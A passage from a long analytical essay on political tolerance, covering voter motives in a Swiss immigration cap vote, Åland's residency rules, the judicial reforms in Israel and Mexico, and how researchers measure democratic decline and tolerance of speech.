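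Chang has a separate objection to voters who want to protect wages. In *Immigration Restrictions as Employment Discrimination*, he argues that the United States discriminates against foreigners when it reserves jobs for its own people, because it treats applicants differently according to where and to whom they were born. His argument is a form of the rights test and applies whatever the voters' motives. Anyone who accepts it doesn't need the comparison with segregation, which matters most to people who think a country may put its own workers first but still want to object to prejudice.

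Discounting only the prejudiced votes would have been almost impossible in 2014. The initiative won by 0.6 percentage points, so removing just over 1 per cent of its supporters would have reversed the result, and no survey can identify motives that precisely. The most common reason supporters gave in 2026, that immigration was too high, restates the preference. A voter might say it because he can't find a flat, because he dislikes his Kosovan neighbours, or both. Concern about crime is no easier to classify. In gfs.bern's survey, 90 per cent of supporters and 28 per cent of opponents agreed that reducing immigration was necessary to curb crime. Some may have believed this because they had read crime statistics, and others because they already distrusted foreigners.

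Even *Überfremdung*, the reason that looks most hostile, may not reflect hostility. An elderly woman who no longer understands the conversations on her bus may feel like a stranger without wishing anyone ill. If the official still excluded everyone who gave it as their main reason, support for the cap in 2026 would have fallen from about 45 points to 41.

Opponents of the cap had mixed reasons too. The main reason for 12 per cent of them was the shortage of skilled workers, and 14 per cent had moral or humanitarian reasons. Patrick Leisibach, a migration expert at the think tank Avenir Suisse, told reporters that people wondered who would serve them in restaurants and look after them when they were old, according to Vesti.bg. A person can want foreigners to come and work without regarding them as equals. Under the content test, that preference counts because it is personal, but the humanitarian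 one is excluded because it is external. Removing the humanitarian opponents takes almost 8 points from the no side, while removing the supporters who named *Überfremdung* takes about 4 from the yes side. The test therefore excludes more people for compassion than for dislike of foreigners, though the cap still fails, by 47 to 41.

### The islands that restrict who buys land

Åland is a Finnish group of islands between Sweden and mainland Finland, and most of its roughly 30,000 people speak Swedish. Anyone without the regional right of domicile, *hembygdsrätt*, needs permission to buy land or run a business there, and cannot vote for the regional parliament. Children get the right from a parent who has it. Others can apply after living on the islands for five years, if they are Finnish citizens and speak adequate Swedish.

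People usually defend these rules as an external protection for a minority. But an islander may support them because she wants to keep hearing Swedish in the shops, just as a Swiss voter may support the cap because he wants to keep hearing Swiss German. The two preferences have the same content, and neither requires hostility. Anyone who approves of hers and calls his intolerant has to point to a difference in their circumstances.

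The obvious argument for Åland's restrictions is its small size. Finland has about 5.6 million people, so if 1 per cent of them moved to Åland, they would outnumber the islanders by almost two to one. But Switzerland is also small compared with the EU. If 1 per cent of the EU's 450 million people moved there, they would make up about a third of the population. The Swiss argument is weaker than Åland's, but someone who accepts Åland's can't dismiss it out of hand.

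Finland also promised to protect the islanders' language and land. Most of them had wanted to join Sweden after Finland became independent in 1917, but in 1921 the League of Nations left the islands under Finnish rule, and Finland made the promise then. The EU accepted the restrictions when Finland joined it in 1995. Switzerland, by contrast, had agreed to let EU citizens in. Finland's promise is a good reason for it to keep the rules, but it doesn't show that the islanders' preference is more tolerant than the Swiss one, because they would have wanted the same protection without the promise.

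The most persuasive difference is how much each rule harms the people it affects. A Finn can move to Åland and rent a flat, and if he can't buy a house by the sea there, he can buy one elsewhere in Finland. A Syrian whom Switzerland stops from joining his wife may lose his family life. The harm depends on who is excluded, so this difference does not justify judging every immigration restriction differently from Åland's rules. Switzerland also limits purchases of holiday homes by people who live abroad, and anyone who accepts Åland's rule on land has little reason to call that limit intolerant. Åland's rule on voting is harder to defend than its rule on land, because it leaves some residents without a say in the regional laws they live under.

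### Limiting numbers and choosing by race or religion

A country can limit how many people it admits without choosing them by race or religion. It can also admit unlimited numbers of Christians and no Muslims. The second policy can fail the reciprocity test while the first passes. A Muslim citizen of Switzerland could accept a cap on the total population as an equal, even if he voted against it. He could not accept a ban on Muslim immigrants as an equal, because it would imply that his own country wanted fewer people like him. Wellman used this point, which he took from the philosopher Michael Blake, to explain why a state's freedom to exclude does not extend to racist exclusion.

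The argument protects Muslims abroad only if some Muslims are already citizens. A country with no Muslim citizens could ban all Muslim immigrants without insulting any of its own people. Objecting to that ban requires giving foreigners' claims some weight, as Miller does when he says that the state owes them reasons. If foreigners' claims have the same weight as citizens', as Carens holds, most numerical limits would also fail the reciprocity test, since few people would accept them from behind his veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they were born in a poor country.

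Selection by race or religion fails the rights test, and a numerical limit passes, if the test's list includes a right not to suffer racial or religious discrimination but no right to enter a foreign country. Most governments take this position. If the list includes Carens's freedom of movement, both policies fail. Selection by race or religion fails the motive test when it is motivated by hostility, which is likely but not certain. A government might prefer refugees of one religion because they are being persecuted for it. The motive test also discounts hostile votes for a numerical limit, though it doesn't rule out the limit itself. The content test can't reliably distinguish the two policies, because a voter may have a personal reason for wanting either.

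Both policies usually pass the effects test if only citizens count, because citizens can later vote to change them. One exception is the provision in the Swiss proposal that would have barred provisionally admitted people from citizenship, and so from voting in national referendums, once the population passed 9.5 million. Like the children whom the Santa Clara rule excluded, these people were already residents and would have lost their chance to help change the rule. Leaving a treaty could also be hard to reverse, because the EU would not have to let Switzerland back in on the old terms.

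A rule may select people by race without mentioning it. From 1901, Australia let immigration officers give applicants a dictation test in any European language, so an officer could keep out a Chinese applicant who spoke English by testing him in another language. Åland also has a language requirement, but newcomers know in advance which language it is and have five years to learn it. The Swiss cap was closer to Åland's rule than to Australia's, since officials could not have chosen whom it applied to. But the initiative did not specify what further measures the government would take to stay below the cap, and those could have been neutral or discriminatory.

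Some progressive voters would also like their country to select immigrants, by refusing applicants who think that wives should obey their husbands or that homosexuality should be a crime. This selects by opinion, which people can change, and supporters can say it protects the equal standing of women and gay people. But officials can't easily check opinions, so they may use nationality or religion instead. They could then refuse a gay Iranian because of the views he was fleeing. A voter who would exclude evangelical Christians from Nigeria to protect gay people should be judged the same way as one who would exclude Muslims from Syria to protect women.

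## Majorities that weaken their courts: Israel and Mexico

People who lose a vote on immigration can campaign for a different limit at the next election. A vote to weaken the courts is different, because judges may have to decide whether that election is fair. In recent years, a right-wing government in Israel and a left-wing one in Mexico have changed how their courts work. Both said they were taking power from unelected judges and giving it back to voters.

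### Israel's fight over reasonableness and appointments

Israel has no single written constitution. Its Basic Laws rank above other laws, but the parliament, the Knesset, can pass them by an ordinary majority, according to Monash Lens' *Israel’s Supreme Court ruling* (2024). The government normally controls the Knesset, which has only one chamber, so the Supreme Court is the main check on both.

The doctrine of reasonableness let the court overrule government decisions that judges considered "extremely unreasonable", as JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court strikes down key component of proposed judicial reforms* (2024) explains. In January 2023, the court used it to rule against the appointment of Aryeh Deri, a party leader, as a minister. The Knesset had just changed a Basic Law so that he could serve. The court still found the appointment unreasonable because of his criminal convictions and because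 he had told a court that he would retire from public life, as WRAL's *What we know about Israel’s Supreme Court ruling on Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul* reports.

Six months later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition amended the Basic Law on the judiciary. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the amendment barred every court from judging the reasonableness of any decision by the cabinet, the prime minister or another minister. Judges could still overturn a decision on other grounds, for example if it broke a statute. The amendment passed 64 to 0 because the opposition boycotted the vote. Hundreds of thousands of Israelis protested.

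The Supreme Court struck the amendment down on 1 January 2024, with all fifteen judges sitting together for the first time. According to Versa's *Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset*, twelve judges held that the court may review Basic Laws in extreme cases, and eight held that this was such a case. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, noted that the Knesset could still pass a softer version.

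In March 2025, the coalition changed how Israel appoints its judges. They are chosen by a committee of nine, which until then had three Supreme Court judges, two representatives of the bar association, two ministers and two members of the Knesset. A Supreme Court appointment needed seven votes, so the three judges could block one by voting together. The new law replaces the bar's representatives with two lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. It also lowers the threshold to five votes, which must include one from each political side, according to Globes' *החוק לשינוי הרכב הוועדה לבחירת שופטים בוטל בטרומית*. The coalition would have four of the nine votes, so it could fill a Supreme Court seat even if all three judges objected, but only with one of the opposition's two votes.

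The government's lawyers argued that judges had too much influence over who became a judge, and that elected officials should have more say because the court can overturn laws. Petitioners answered that politicians would choose judges for their loyalty, according to JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee*. The Knesset told the court that greater public trust and a more diverse judiciary could justify lower professional standards, as The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing* reports.

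Netanyahu's bloc lost its majority in the election of 27 October 2026. On 30 November, the new Knesset passed a bill to repeal the appointments law in the first of three readings. Khaleej Times' *Israel parliament passes key step to overturn Netanyahu's judicial reform* (2026) gives the vote as 60 to 43, while The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading* gives it as 60 to 4. Israeli outlets disagree about whether the law had taken effect when the new Knesset began its term.

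### Mexico elects its judges

Mexico's reform went much further. In September 2024, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's party, Morena, and its allies amended the constitution so that voters would elect every judge in the country, from local courts to the Supreme Court. That November, opponents asked the Supreme Court to strike down parts of the amendment, but only seven of its eleven judges were willing, and eight were needed.

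López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, defends the reform by pointing to the old system, in which the president sent the Senate a shortlist for each Supreme Court seat. She also accuses the former judiciary of nepotism and links to powerful economic groups, as La Razón's *Sheinbaum respalda ajustes a elección judicial* (2026) reports. But committees from the executive, the legislature and the judiciary each nominate candidates for voters to choose from, and Morena and its allies control the first two branches.

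The first election, in June 2025, filled the Supreme Court, a new tribunal that disciplines judges, and about half of the other federal posts. Turnout was 13 per cent, according to El Cronista's *El verdadero motivo de Claudia Sheinbaum para posponer la reforma judicial*, compared with about 61 per cent in the presidential election a year earlier. Voters faced ballot papers up to 60 centimetres long, full of names they did not know, and many brought printed lists of candidates to pick, known as *acordeones*. At that turnout, any group that could bring out 7 per cent of the electorate could outvote everyone else.

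The opposition had urged people to stay at home, so some of those who did not vote were protesting. Others may have been willing to vote but unable to choose between candidates they did not know. Either way, the low turnout weakens the claim that the reform moved power to the voters, since an organised party gains most from an election that few people follow.

The government accepted some of the criticism. In June 2026 it published an amendment that moves the second election from 2027 to 4 June 2028, according to El Universal's *Sheinbaum destaca publicación en el DOF de reformas aprobadas*. Each branch will nominate two candidates per post instead of three, and candidates may have to pass a test of legal knowledge. La Razón's *CSP blinda el rediseño de la reforma judicial* (2026) lists Morena and two allied parties in favour and the three main opposition parties against. Aristegui Noticias'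 *Cuando perdimos el juicio* complains of new judges who barely know the law, and a test could keep out such candidates. But El Cronista reports that constitutional experts fear the body vetting candidates will increase political control, because its members depend on the three branches.

### Waldron's argument and its conditions

Supporters of both reforms could draw on Jeremy Waldron, a leading critic of judicial review who also defends bans on hate speech. In "The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review" (2006), he notes that people who care about rights disagree about what those rights require, and somebody has to settle the disagreement. Courts do so by counting votes, as parliaments do, but the voters are a handful of judges instead of the representatives of millions of citizens. The Israeli court, for example, voided the amendment by eight votes to seven.

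Waldron also doubts that judges reach better answers. They have to fit their reasoning to precedents and the words of a constitution, whereas legislators can directly discuss questions such as whether abortion is wrong. If courts do not clearly do better, a citizen on the losing side can reasonably ask why a judge's opinion should count for so much more than his own.

He limits the argument to societies that meet four conditions:

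- The democratic institutions work reasonably well, with a legislature that all adults can vote for.
- The courts also work reasonably well, and are independent enough to uphold the law.
- Most people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- People disagree about rights in good faith.

Waldron objects to courts striking down legislation, but not to courts reviewing what ministers do, so his argument gives no direct support to Israel's 2023 amendment, which protected ministers' decisions. It applies much better to the January 2024 ruling, in which judges struck down that amendment, a law the Knesset had passed about the judges' own powers. His argument also doesn't support electing judges. His second condition assumes that courts can apply the law without worrying about their popularity, and Mexican judges may now need a party's help to win their seats.

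Israel also does not meet the first condition for some of the people it governs. Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli military rule and cannot vote for the Knesset. In 2017 the Knesset passed a law that would have let the state take over private Palestinian land on which settlers had built. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2020. Waldron's complaint that judges override the voters' representatives has little force here, because the landowners had no representatives in the Knesset.

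### What courts do for the losing side

The usual defence of judicial review is that majorities cannot be trusted with the rights of minorities. Waldron partly agrees. He distinguishes the people whose rights are at stake from the people who vote, and thinks that tyranny is a real danger when the voting majority also gain from the decision. But he points out that many disputes don't divide people this way. For example, there are men and women on both sides of the abortion debate.

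The legal scholar John Hart Ely offered another defence in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that judges should leave most moral questions to legislatures and concentrate on keeping the political process open. Those in power have an interest in changing the rules to stay there, so they can't be relied on to police themselves. Waldron's argument is weakest against this defence, because it appeals to the authority of voters and so assumes that they can still change the government.

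In Israel, a committee made up mostly of party representatives decides who may stand for the Knesset. Before the 2022 election it banned Balad, an Arab party, and the Supreme Court reversed the ban. Arab lawmakers give the new anti-Netanyahu bloc its majority, according to Khaleej Times, so the repeal of the appointments law depends on them. If earlier courts had let the committee exclude Arab parties, the bloc might not have had the votes.

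The court also protects members of the majority. In 2026 the Knesset passed a temporary law that stopped the authorities from arresting or investigating ultra-Orthodox men who ignored military call-ups. Arutz Sheva's *בג"ץ ביטל פה אחד את החוק שהקפיא את מעצרי העריקים החרדים* reports that nine judges struck it down unanimously because it differed too much from the bill that had passed its first reading. Eight also thought it seriously violated the right to equality. The law disadvantaged the citizens who do serve, most of whom belong to Israel's Jewish majority. A coalition that needs a small party's votes can pass a law that most citizens would reject, so a court that overrules parliament isn't necessarily overruling the public.

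### Rejecting rights or rejecting their guardian

Someone can believe in free speech and equality and still think judges have too much power to define them. In Britain, courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. In Germany, politicians choose the judges of the constitutional court. Most American states elect at least some of their judges. Few people would call these arrangements illiberal just because they give judges less control over the law or over their own appointment.

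The public arguments for both reforms were mostly about the courts rather than the rights they protect. *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government’s judicial reforms* (Rosenberg, 2026) quotes Simcha Rothman, one of the architects of Israel's reform, as saying that it was "inconceivable that judges should have a veto over who joins them". *Judicial reform laws headed for repeal*, from Israel National News, reports that the outgoing justice minister, Yariv Levin, complained of "friends appointing friends". Sheinbaum's charge of nepotism is almost the same complaint from the left. A voter could agree with this complaint and still want exactly the same rights as the reform's opponents.

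Politicians have a reason to phrase their case this way, so their speeches are weak evidence of what they want. Some supporters of a weaker court in Israel wanted it because the court had blocked the settlement law or the exemptions for ultra-Orthodox men. Mexico has similar cases. It requires judges to jail people accused of certain crimes before any trial, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violates the right to liberty. Morena later added crimes to the list. A Mexican who wants judges to stop releasing suspects and an Israeli who wants them to stop protecting Palestinian land both oppose the courts because of the rights they protect.

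A better sign is whether people support the same rule when it helps their opponents. If Gadi Eisenkot, the former army chief who leads the new majority in the Knesset, forms a government, the 2025 law would give his coalition four of the nine votes on the appointments committee. His bloc is voting to give up that advantage. Rothman and the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, still defended the law after the election, although their rivals stood to use it first. Both sides may have tactical reasons, since Eisenkot's allies may expect the present judges to agree with them, and Netanyahu was still hoping to stay in power. But their behaviour fits a real disagreement about courts at least as well as an attempt to gain power. Morena has not yet been in opposition under its own rules.

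### Why everything turns on a forecast

Four of the five tests give little help here. The content test excludes nearly everyone's preferences, because a preference about who appoints judges is about how the whole country is governed. The motive test excludes some kinds of hostility, but not dislike of judges. The rights test would apply only if people had a basic right to a particular way of choosing judges, and Germany or the United States would then be violating it. Both reforms could pass the reciprocity test, since their rules apply to whoever is in power.

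The effects test matters more, because opponents in both countries feared that they could not reverse the result. On paper, an ordinary majority can repeal Israel's reforms, just as one passed them. To reverse Mexico's, the opposition would need two-thirds of the votes in both chambers of Congress and the approval of most state legislatures. In 2024, Morena and its allies won 364 of the 500 seats in the lower house with about 54 per cent of the vote, but a future majority of voters might not win as many seats.

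An amendment of October 2024 also bars Mexican judges from hearing challenges to constitutional amendments, so even a fully independent court could not stop one that tilted elections. Sheinbaum plans to return to electoral reform after the 2027 elections, cutting parties' public funding and changing the seats they receive through proportional lists, according to Sociedad Noticias' *Sheinbaum retomará reforma electoral después de las elecciones de 2027* (2026). Such changes can save money, and voters may like them, but smaller parties often depend on that funding and those seats. Under another amendment, published in 2026, the electoral courts will also have to decide whether foreign interference is a reason to annul an election. In 2025, voters elected two of the seven judges on the highest electoral court, from candidates nominated in the same way as the rest.

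This shows that fewer people could stop Morena if it tried to prevent a fair election, not that it will try. To apply the effects test, one has to estimate how likely the government is to try and how much the reform raises its chance of success. Suppose an independent court would let an unfair election rule stand one time in ten, and a weakened court four times in ten. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the government will pass such a rule would conclude that the reform raises the risk of an unfair election from 5 per cent to 20. For someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent, the risk rises from 0.5 per cent to 2. The two agree about the courts, but the first sees ten times as much added risk as the second because the first trusts the government less.

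An Israeli liberal who was certain that Netanyahu would abuse a weaker court may find Sheinbaum's promises credible, and a Mexican conservative may make the opposite mistake by trusting Netanyahu and distrusting Sheinbaum. Both may be sincere, but Rawls also required good reasons before anyone restrains the intolerant. One precaution is to write down an estimate of the risk of abuse before learning which party proposed the reform, though this is difficult because a party's record is also relevant evidence.

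The government lost Israel's 2026 election and its opponents are repealing the reform, but this is weaker evidence against the pessimists than it seems, because the court and the protests had already largely held the reform back. The court struck down the reasonableness amendment after five months, and the appointments law had not taken effect before the vote. Levin had also refused to convene the appointments committee for about a year and a half, according to Israel National News' *Supreme Court Order*, and in 2026 judges ordered him to act so that courts could fill their vacancies before the election. It remains unknown what would have happened under the full reform.

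### Whether experts can see democracy declining

If the effects test depends on forecasts, it would help to know how often elected governments have damaged democracy. The best-known figures come from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, which asks several experts on each country to rate things that can't be counted directly, such as how far the government respects court rulings. In its report on 2022, V-Dem concluded that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies, and that the level of democracy experienced by the average person was no higher than in 1986.

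The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this picture in "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024). They collected indicators that need little judgement, including how often ruling parties lose elections, how large their winning margins are, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are killed or jailed. Together, these showed little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Ruling parties, for example, were losing elections about as often as before.

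Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become gloomier, perhaps because the media report so much about democratic decline, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. They saw a problem with the second explanation, because subtle methods that work should help ruling parties win more often. They did not rule out a decline that only expert judgement can detect, but argued that the existing evidence did not establish one.

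Part of the disagreement comes from whether one averages over people or countries. V-Dem's most dramatic figures weight each country by its population. If India's score fell by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the world average per person would fall by about 0.05, because India has over a sixth of the world's people. The average across 179 countries would fall by less than 0.002. Both numbers would be correct, but the larger drop would sound like a crisis while revealing little about how governments usually behave, which the country average measures better.

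Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, most of them connected to V-Dem, defended expert ratings in the same journal. They argued that supposedly objective indicators also require judgement, such as deciding whether a journalist was killed because of her work. Such indicators also leave out much of what makes an election fair, since a government can keep its opponents off television for months and still lose. They also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for an expert who is stricter than the others, though a change of mood among all the experts at once would be harder to detect.

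A third group, led by Daniel Weitzel, used observable facts to predict what expert ratings should have been. They found a decline that started later and was smaller than some of the original ratings suggested, or possibly no decline at all. This seems the fairest summary of the evidence so far, and it is a reason to distrust anyone who treats a weakened court as the first step towards dictatorship. But an average is weak evidence about any one country. Objective indicators also help least with courts, because researchers can count the judges a government replaces but not the rulings those judges were afraid to make.

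### How the same observers judged both reforms

If experts were harder on the right than on the left, we would expect them to have condemned Israel's reform more than Mexico's. No published study appears to have used the same raters to score both, and democracy indices allow only rough comparisons. V-Dem downgraded Israel from a liberal democracy to an electoral one in its report on 2023, partly because of the reasonableness amendment, which the court struck down on 1 January 2024. V-Dem had never rated Mexico a liberal democracy, so it could not downgrade Mexico in the same way in 2024. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, rated Israel "free" and Mexico "partly free" both before and after their reforms. Annual ratings also reflect other events that year, such as Israel's war in Gaza or the murders of candidates in Mexico.

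The Biden administration criticised both reforms. It said it was "unfortunate" that Israel's 2023 amendment had passed with such a narrow majority. A year later, its ambassador to Mexico made a stronger criticism, calling the election of judges "a major risk" to Mexican democracy. American companies with investments in Mexico were worried about its courts, which may have influenced what he said, as may political sympathy. But the statements show little sign of indulgence towards a left-wing government. The stronger criticism was also of the more sweeping reform, since Israel removed one ground for overturning ministers' decisions while Mexico set out to replace every judge.

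## How survey researchers decide who is intolerant

American political scientists usually call people tolerant if they would let others speak, teach and publish despite objecting to their ideas. But whether liberals or conservatives look less tolerant can depend on which groups or statements researchers ask about.

### Stouffer's list

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer ran a pioneering survey of this kind in 1954, when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for Communists in public life. Stouffer gave the same questionnaire to samples of the public and of community leaders, according to ICPSR's *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties Study, 1954*. Smith (2009) explains in *A Review of the Stouffer Civil Liberties Items on the General Social Survey* that Stouffer asked about Communists, socialists and opponents of all religion. For each group, Stouffer asked whether people would let a member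 give a speech in their town, teach at a college, or have a book in the public library.

Heterodox Academy, an American group that campaigns for open debate in universities, reports that only 2.3 per cent of 4,933 members of the public would have let an admitted Communist keep all of their rights. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Liberties Upheld More by Community* reported that community leaders were about twice as willing as the public to let a Communist speak. Younger and better-educated people were also more tolerant.

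All three groups were more unpopular on the right than on the left, so the questions could not separate tolerance from sympathy. Suppose a left-wing voter and a right-wing voter would each allow only their own side to speak. On Stouffer's list, the left-wing voter would look perfectly tolerant and the right-wing voter completely intolerant. If Stouffer had asked about three far-right groups, their scores would have been reversed.

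The General Social Survey, a national survey that began in 1972, adopted Stouffer's questions and later added other groups, including gay men, people who want the military to run the country, and people who believe that black people are genetically inferior. In 2008, according to Smith, 82 per cent of Americans would have let a gay man give a speech, but only 41 per cent would have let a Muslim clergyman who preached hatred of the United States do so. The first figure is high partly because few people still objected to gay men, and those who didn't object had nothing to tolerate.

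### Asking people whom they like least

*An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus, 1979) proposed a different method. Interviewers showed people a list of ten groups and asked which they liked least. The list included communists, fascists, the Ku Klux Klan, atheists, and campaigners for and against abortion, and people could also name a group of their own. The interviewer then asked about the rights of whichever group the person had chosen. Typical questions with this method are whether the group's members should be able to hold public rallies or teach in public schools, and whether the government should tap their phones (Sniderman, 2023, *Political Realism*).

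Earlier researchers had found that Americans became much more tolerant between the 1950s and the 1970s. Sullivan and colleagues called this increase illusory because people had become more tolerant of communists, socialists and atheists but intolerant of new groups. About half of conservatives, but only about one in ten liberals, chose two left-wing groups as the ones they most disliked. Sullivan and colleagues also found that education was much less strongly linked to tolerance when people judged a group they had chosen themselves.

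The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed too. In a late-1970s survey that Sniderman cites, 66 per cent of liberals scored high on a broad set of questions about civil liberties, compared with 23 per cent of conservatives. Chong, Citrin and Levy report in *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* that, with the least-liked method, liberals were only 10 per cent more likely than conservatives to count as "more tolerant". The two surveys asked about different things, so the choice of group may not explain all of the narrowing.

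The least-liked method also has problems. It gives the same score to a woman who would ban only the Klan and a woman who would ban all ten groups, as long as both name the Klan as the group they like least. Stouffer's questions would distinguish between them. People who name different groups are also, in effect, answering different questions. The original list included the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small left-wing group that had carried out a murder and a kidnapping. Someone who wanted the government to tap its phones may have been worried about violence, but someone who wanted to tap atheists' phones could hardly give that reason.

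The method does not remove the researcher's influence either. By the researchers' own count, their list had five left-wing groups and three right-wing ones. The finding about education is also open to dispute. *Education and Political Tolerance* (Bobo and Licari, 1989) examined answers to the 1984 General Social Survey from people who disliked the group in question, and found that the better-educated ones were still more tolerant. Scores on a ten-word vocabulary test, used as a rough measure of how well people handle complex ideas, accounted for much of the link between education and tolerance. So education probably does more than make people like left-wing groups.

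I think the least-liked method is better for finding out whether someone would respect the rights of people she hates, and Stouffer's is better for finding out how many kinds of people she would restrict. But both measure only what people would do to a speaker, not what else they want. A segregationist who would let everyone speak, teach and publish gets a perfect score, while a black voter who would let him speak but not teach gets a lower one. The scoring therefore treats a wish to restrict racist speech as intolerant, and Waldron and Dworkin disagreed about whether it is.

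### How liberals lost their lead on racist speech

Chong and colleagues used the General Social Survey to compare Americans in 1976 and 2018. They averaged each person's answers about a speech, a college job and a library book into a score from 0, for refusing all three, to 1, for allowing all three. The questions about a racist described a person who believes that black people are genetically inferior.

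| | Racist, 1976 | Racist, 2018 | Communist or atheist, 1976 | Communist or atheist, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Conservatives | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Under 40 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 40 and over | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| College graduates | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Non-graduates | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Liberals stopped being more tolerant of racist speech than conservatives because they became less tolerant of it, while conservatives barely changed. Younger people went from being more tolerant of it than older people to slightly less tolerant, and graduates lost most of their lead in tolerance over non-graduates. No group in the table became less tolerant of communists and atheists, and the gaps by age and education narrowed only because older people and non-graduates were catching up. Liberals remained more tolerant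 than conservatives of communists and atheists, and also of people who wanted military rule (0.75 to 0.68).

Most of the change in tolerance of racist speech came from younger generations replacing older ones, rather than from individuals changing their minds. Each generation after the baby boomers tolerated such speech less than the one before. Chong and colleagues think younger Americans learned from universities and the media that racist speech threatens equality. As evidence, they found that people who believed in racial equality were more tolerant of racist speech than others in the oldest generations, but less tolerant in the youngest. They did not measure which arguments people had heard, so other explanations are possible.

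### Three sets of statements

The same researchers ran an experiment in 2021 to see whether the pattern held for other kinds of speech. They randomly gave people one of three versions of the same questions. The first version asked whether a humour magazine should lose its mailing privileges for ridiculing "blacks, women, or other minority groups". In the second, the magazine mocked people who warn about climate change, and in the third, it mocked military veterans. Other questions concerned research that might show a group in a bad light and a newspaper advertisement that called, depending on the version, for a return to white colonial rule in Africa, for war against another country, or for helping enemies of the United States.

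Conservatives scored 0.46 for tolerance of the left-wing statements, 0.78 for the right-wing ones, and 0.73 for those that demeaned minorities or women. Liberals scored 0.65, 0.65 and 0.44 respectively. Liberals were equally tolerant of left-wing and right-wing statements unless the statements demeaned minorities or women, whereas conservatives were much less tolerant of the left-wing ones. Averaging these scores differently changes which side looks less tolerant.

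| Statements included | Liberals | Conservatives | Less tolerant side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing only | 0.65 | 0.46 | Conservatives |
| Left-wing and right-wing | 0.65 | 0.62 | Conservatives, slightly |
| All three kinds | 0.58 | 0.66 | Liberals |
| Demeaning to minorities or women only | 0.44 | 0.73 | Liberals |

Each row is a fair summary of the statements it includes. A researcher who thinks demeaning speech is a special case would leave it out and conclude that conservatives are slightly less tolerant. One who thinks it is the most important test of free speech today would include it and conclude the opposite. The versions may also differ in how extreme they are. Helping enemy nations harm the United States sounds close to treason, so some conservatives may have rejected that advertisement for reasons unrelated to left-wing politics.

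In 2016 and 2020, researchers asked California voters whether an event with a speaker invited by a public university should go ahead. When the speaker claimed that colleges admit too many unqualified black and other minority students because of their race, which the researchers considered a moderate claim, 33 per cent of liberals would have allowed the event, compared with 75 per cent of conservatives. Liberals were also less tolerant of a speaker who made a left-wing statement that insults women. When the speaker said that stay-at-home mothers contribute nothing to society, 49 per cent of liberals would have allowed the event, compared with 80 per cent of conservatives.

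Chong and colleagues conclude that liberals follow a fairly consistent principle of objecting to offensive speech about race, gender and religion, whichever side it comes from. Their figures support this better for race than for religion. When the speaker called mosques "breeding grounds for jihadi terrorism", 31 per cent of liberals and 64 per cent of conservatives would have let the event go ahead. When he called the Catholic Church a breeding ground for sexual predators, 67 per cent of both groups would have allowed it. Liberals might explain the difference by pointing out that Muslims are a small minority in America, or that courts and inquiries have documented widespread abuse by priests. But a liberal who gives either reason is relying on more than the principle that nobody should insult a religious group.

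Students' answers also depend on which speakers the survey mentions. Stevens (2018), in *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3*, an essay for Heterodox Academy, used a 2017 survey in which 1,250 American undergraduates marked which of 64 kinds of speaker they might want their college to disinvite. Stevens left out three kinds that both sides wanted to keep away, then took the six that each side most disliked among the rest. On average, 55 per cent of very liberal students might have disinvited a speaker on their side's list, compared with 21 per cent of very conservative students for theirs. The speakers whom liberals disliked may have been worse, so Stevens then compared matched pairs, which removed much of the gap but not all of it. The two sides gave nearly identical answers about Sarah Palin and Barack Obama, and about activists for Blue Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter. But 18 per cent of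 very liberal students might have disinvited someone merely for being a conservative Republican, while 8 per cent of very conservative students might have disinvited someone for being a liberal Democrat.

### After George Floyd's murder

The political scientist Diana Mutz doubted that Americans treat racist speech as a special case, because people who say they would tolerate a communist or a supporter of military rule may rarely think about either. In *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, Mutz (2023) therefore returned to the least-liked method, asking people to choose the group they liked least from nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning ones. She surveyed Americans four times from February 2020 to October 2022, with between 2,601 and 4,124 respondents each time. She asked six questions about the group each person chose, including whether the government should make social media companies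 censor it.

Although the list was balanced, 72 per cent of people in the last survey chose a right-leaning group, and half chose a racist one. Among Democrats, 92 per cent chose a right-leaning group. Republicans were more divided, with 59 per cent choosing a left-leaning group and 41 per cent a right-leaning one. Racist groups were the most common choice even among Republicans, at 30 per cent.

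Democrats were less willing than Republicans to respect the rights of the group they had chosen. Racists were the chosen group for 65 per cent of Democrats, but the gap remained among people who had chosen other groups. Mutz suggests that people who make an exception for racists may find it easier to make exceptions for others. But Republicans were also less tolerant than independents of disliked groups that were not racist. College graduates were more tolerant whichever kind of group they had chosen, and older people were more tolerant of racist groups than younger people were.

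These results weaken the claim that liberals make an exception only for demeaning speech. They do not show that Floyd's murder made Democrats less tolerant, because the gap between the parties already existed in February 2020, and he died that May. The gap may also partly reflect how strongly people disliked the groups they chose. The method identifies the group each person likes least, but some people dislike their chosen group more than others do. A Democrat who chooses white supremacists may hate them, while a Republican may find his group only irritating and name it because the survey asks him to choose one.

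### Authoritarianism on the right and the left

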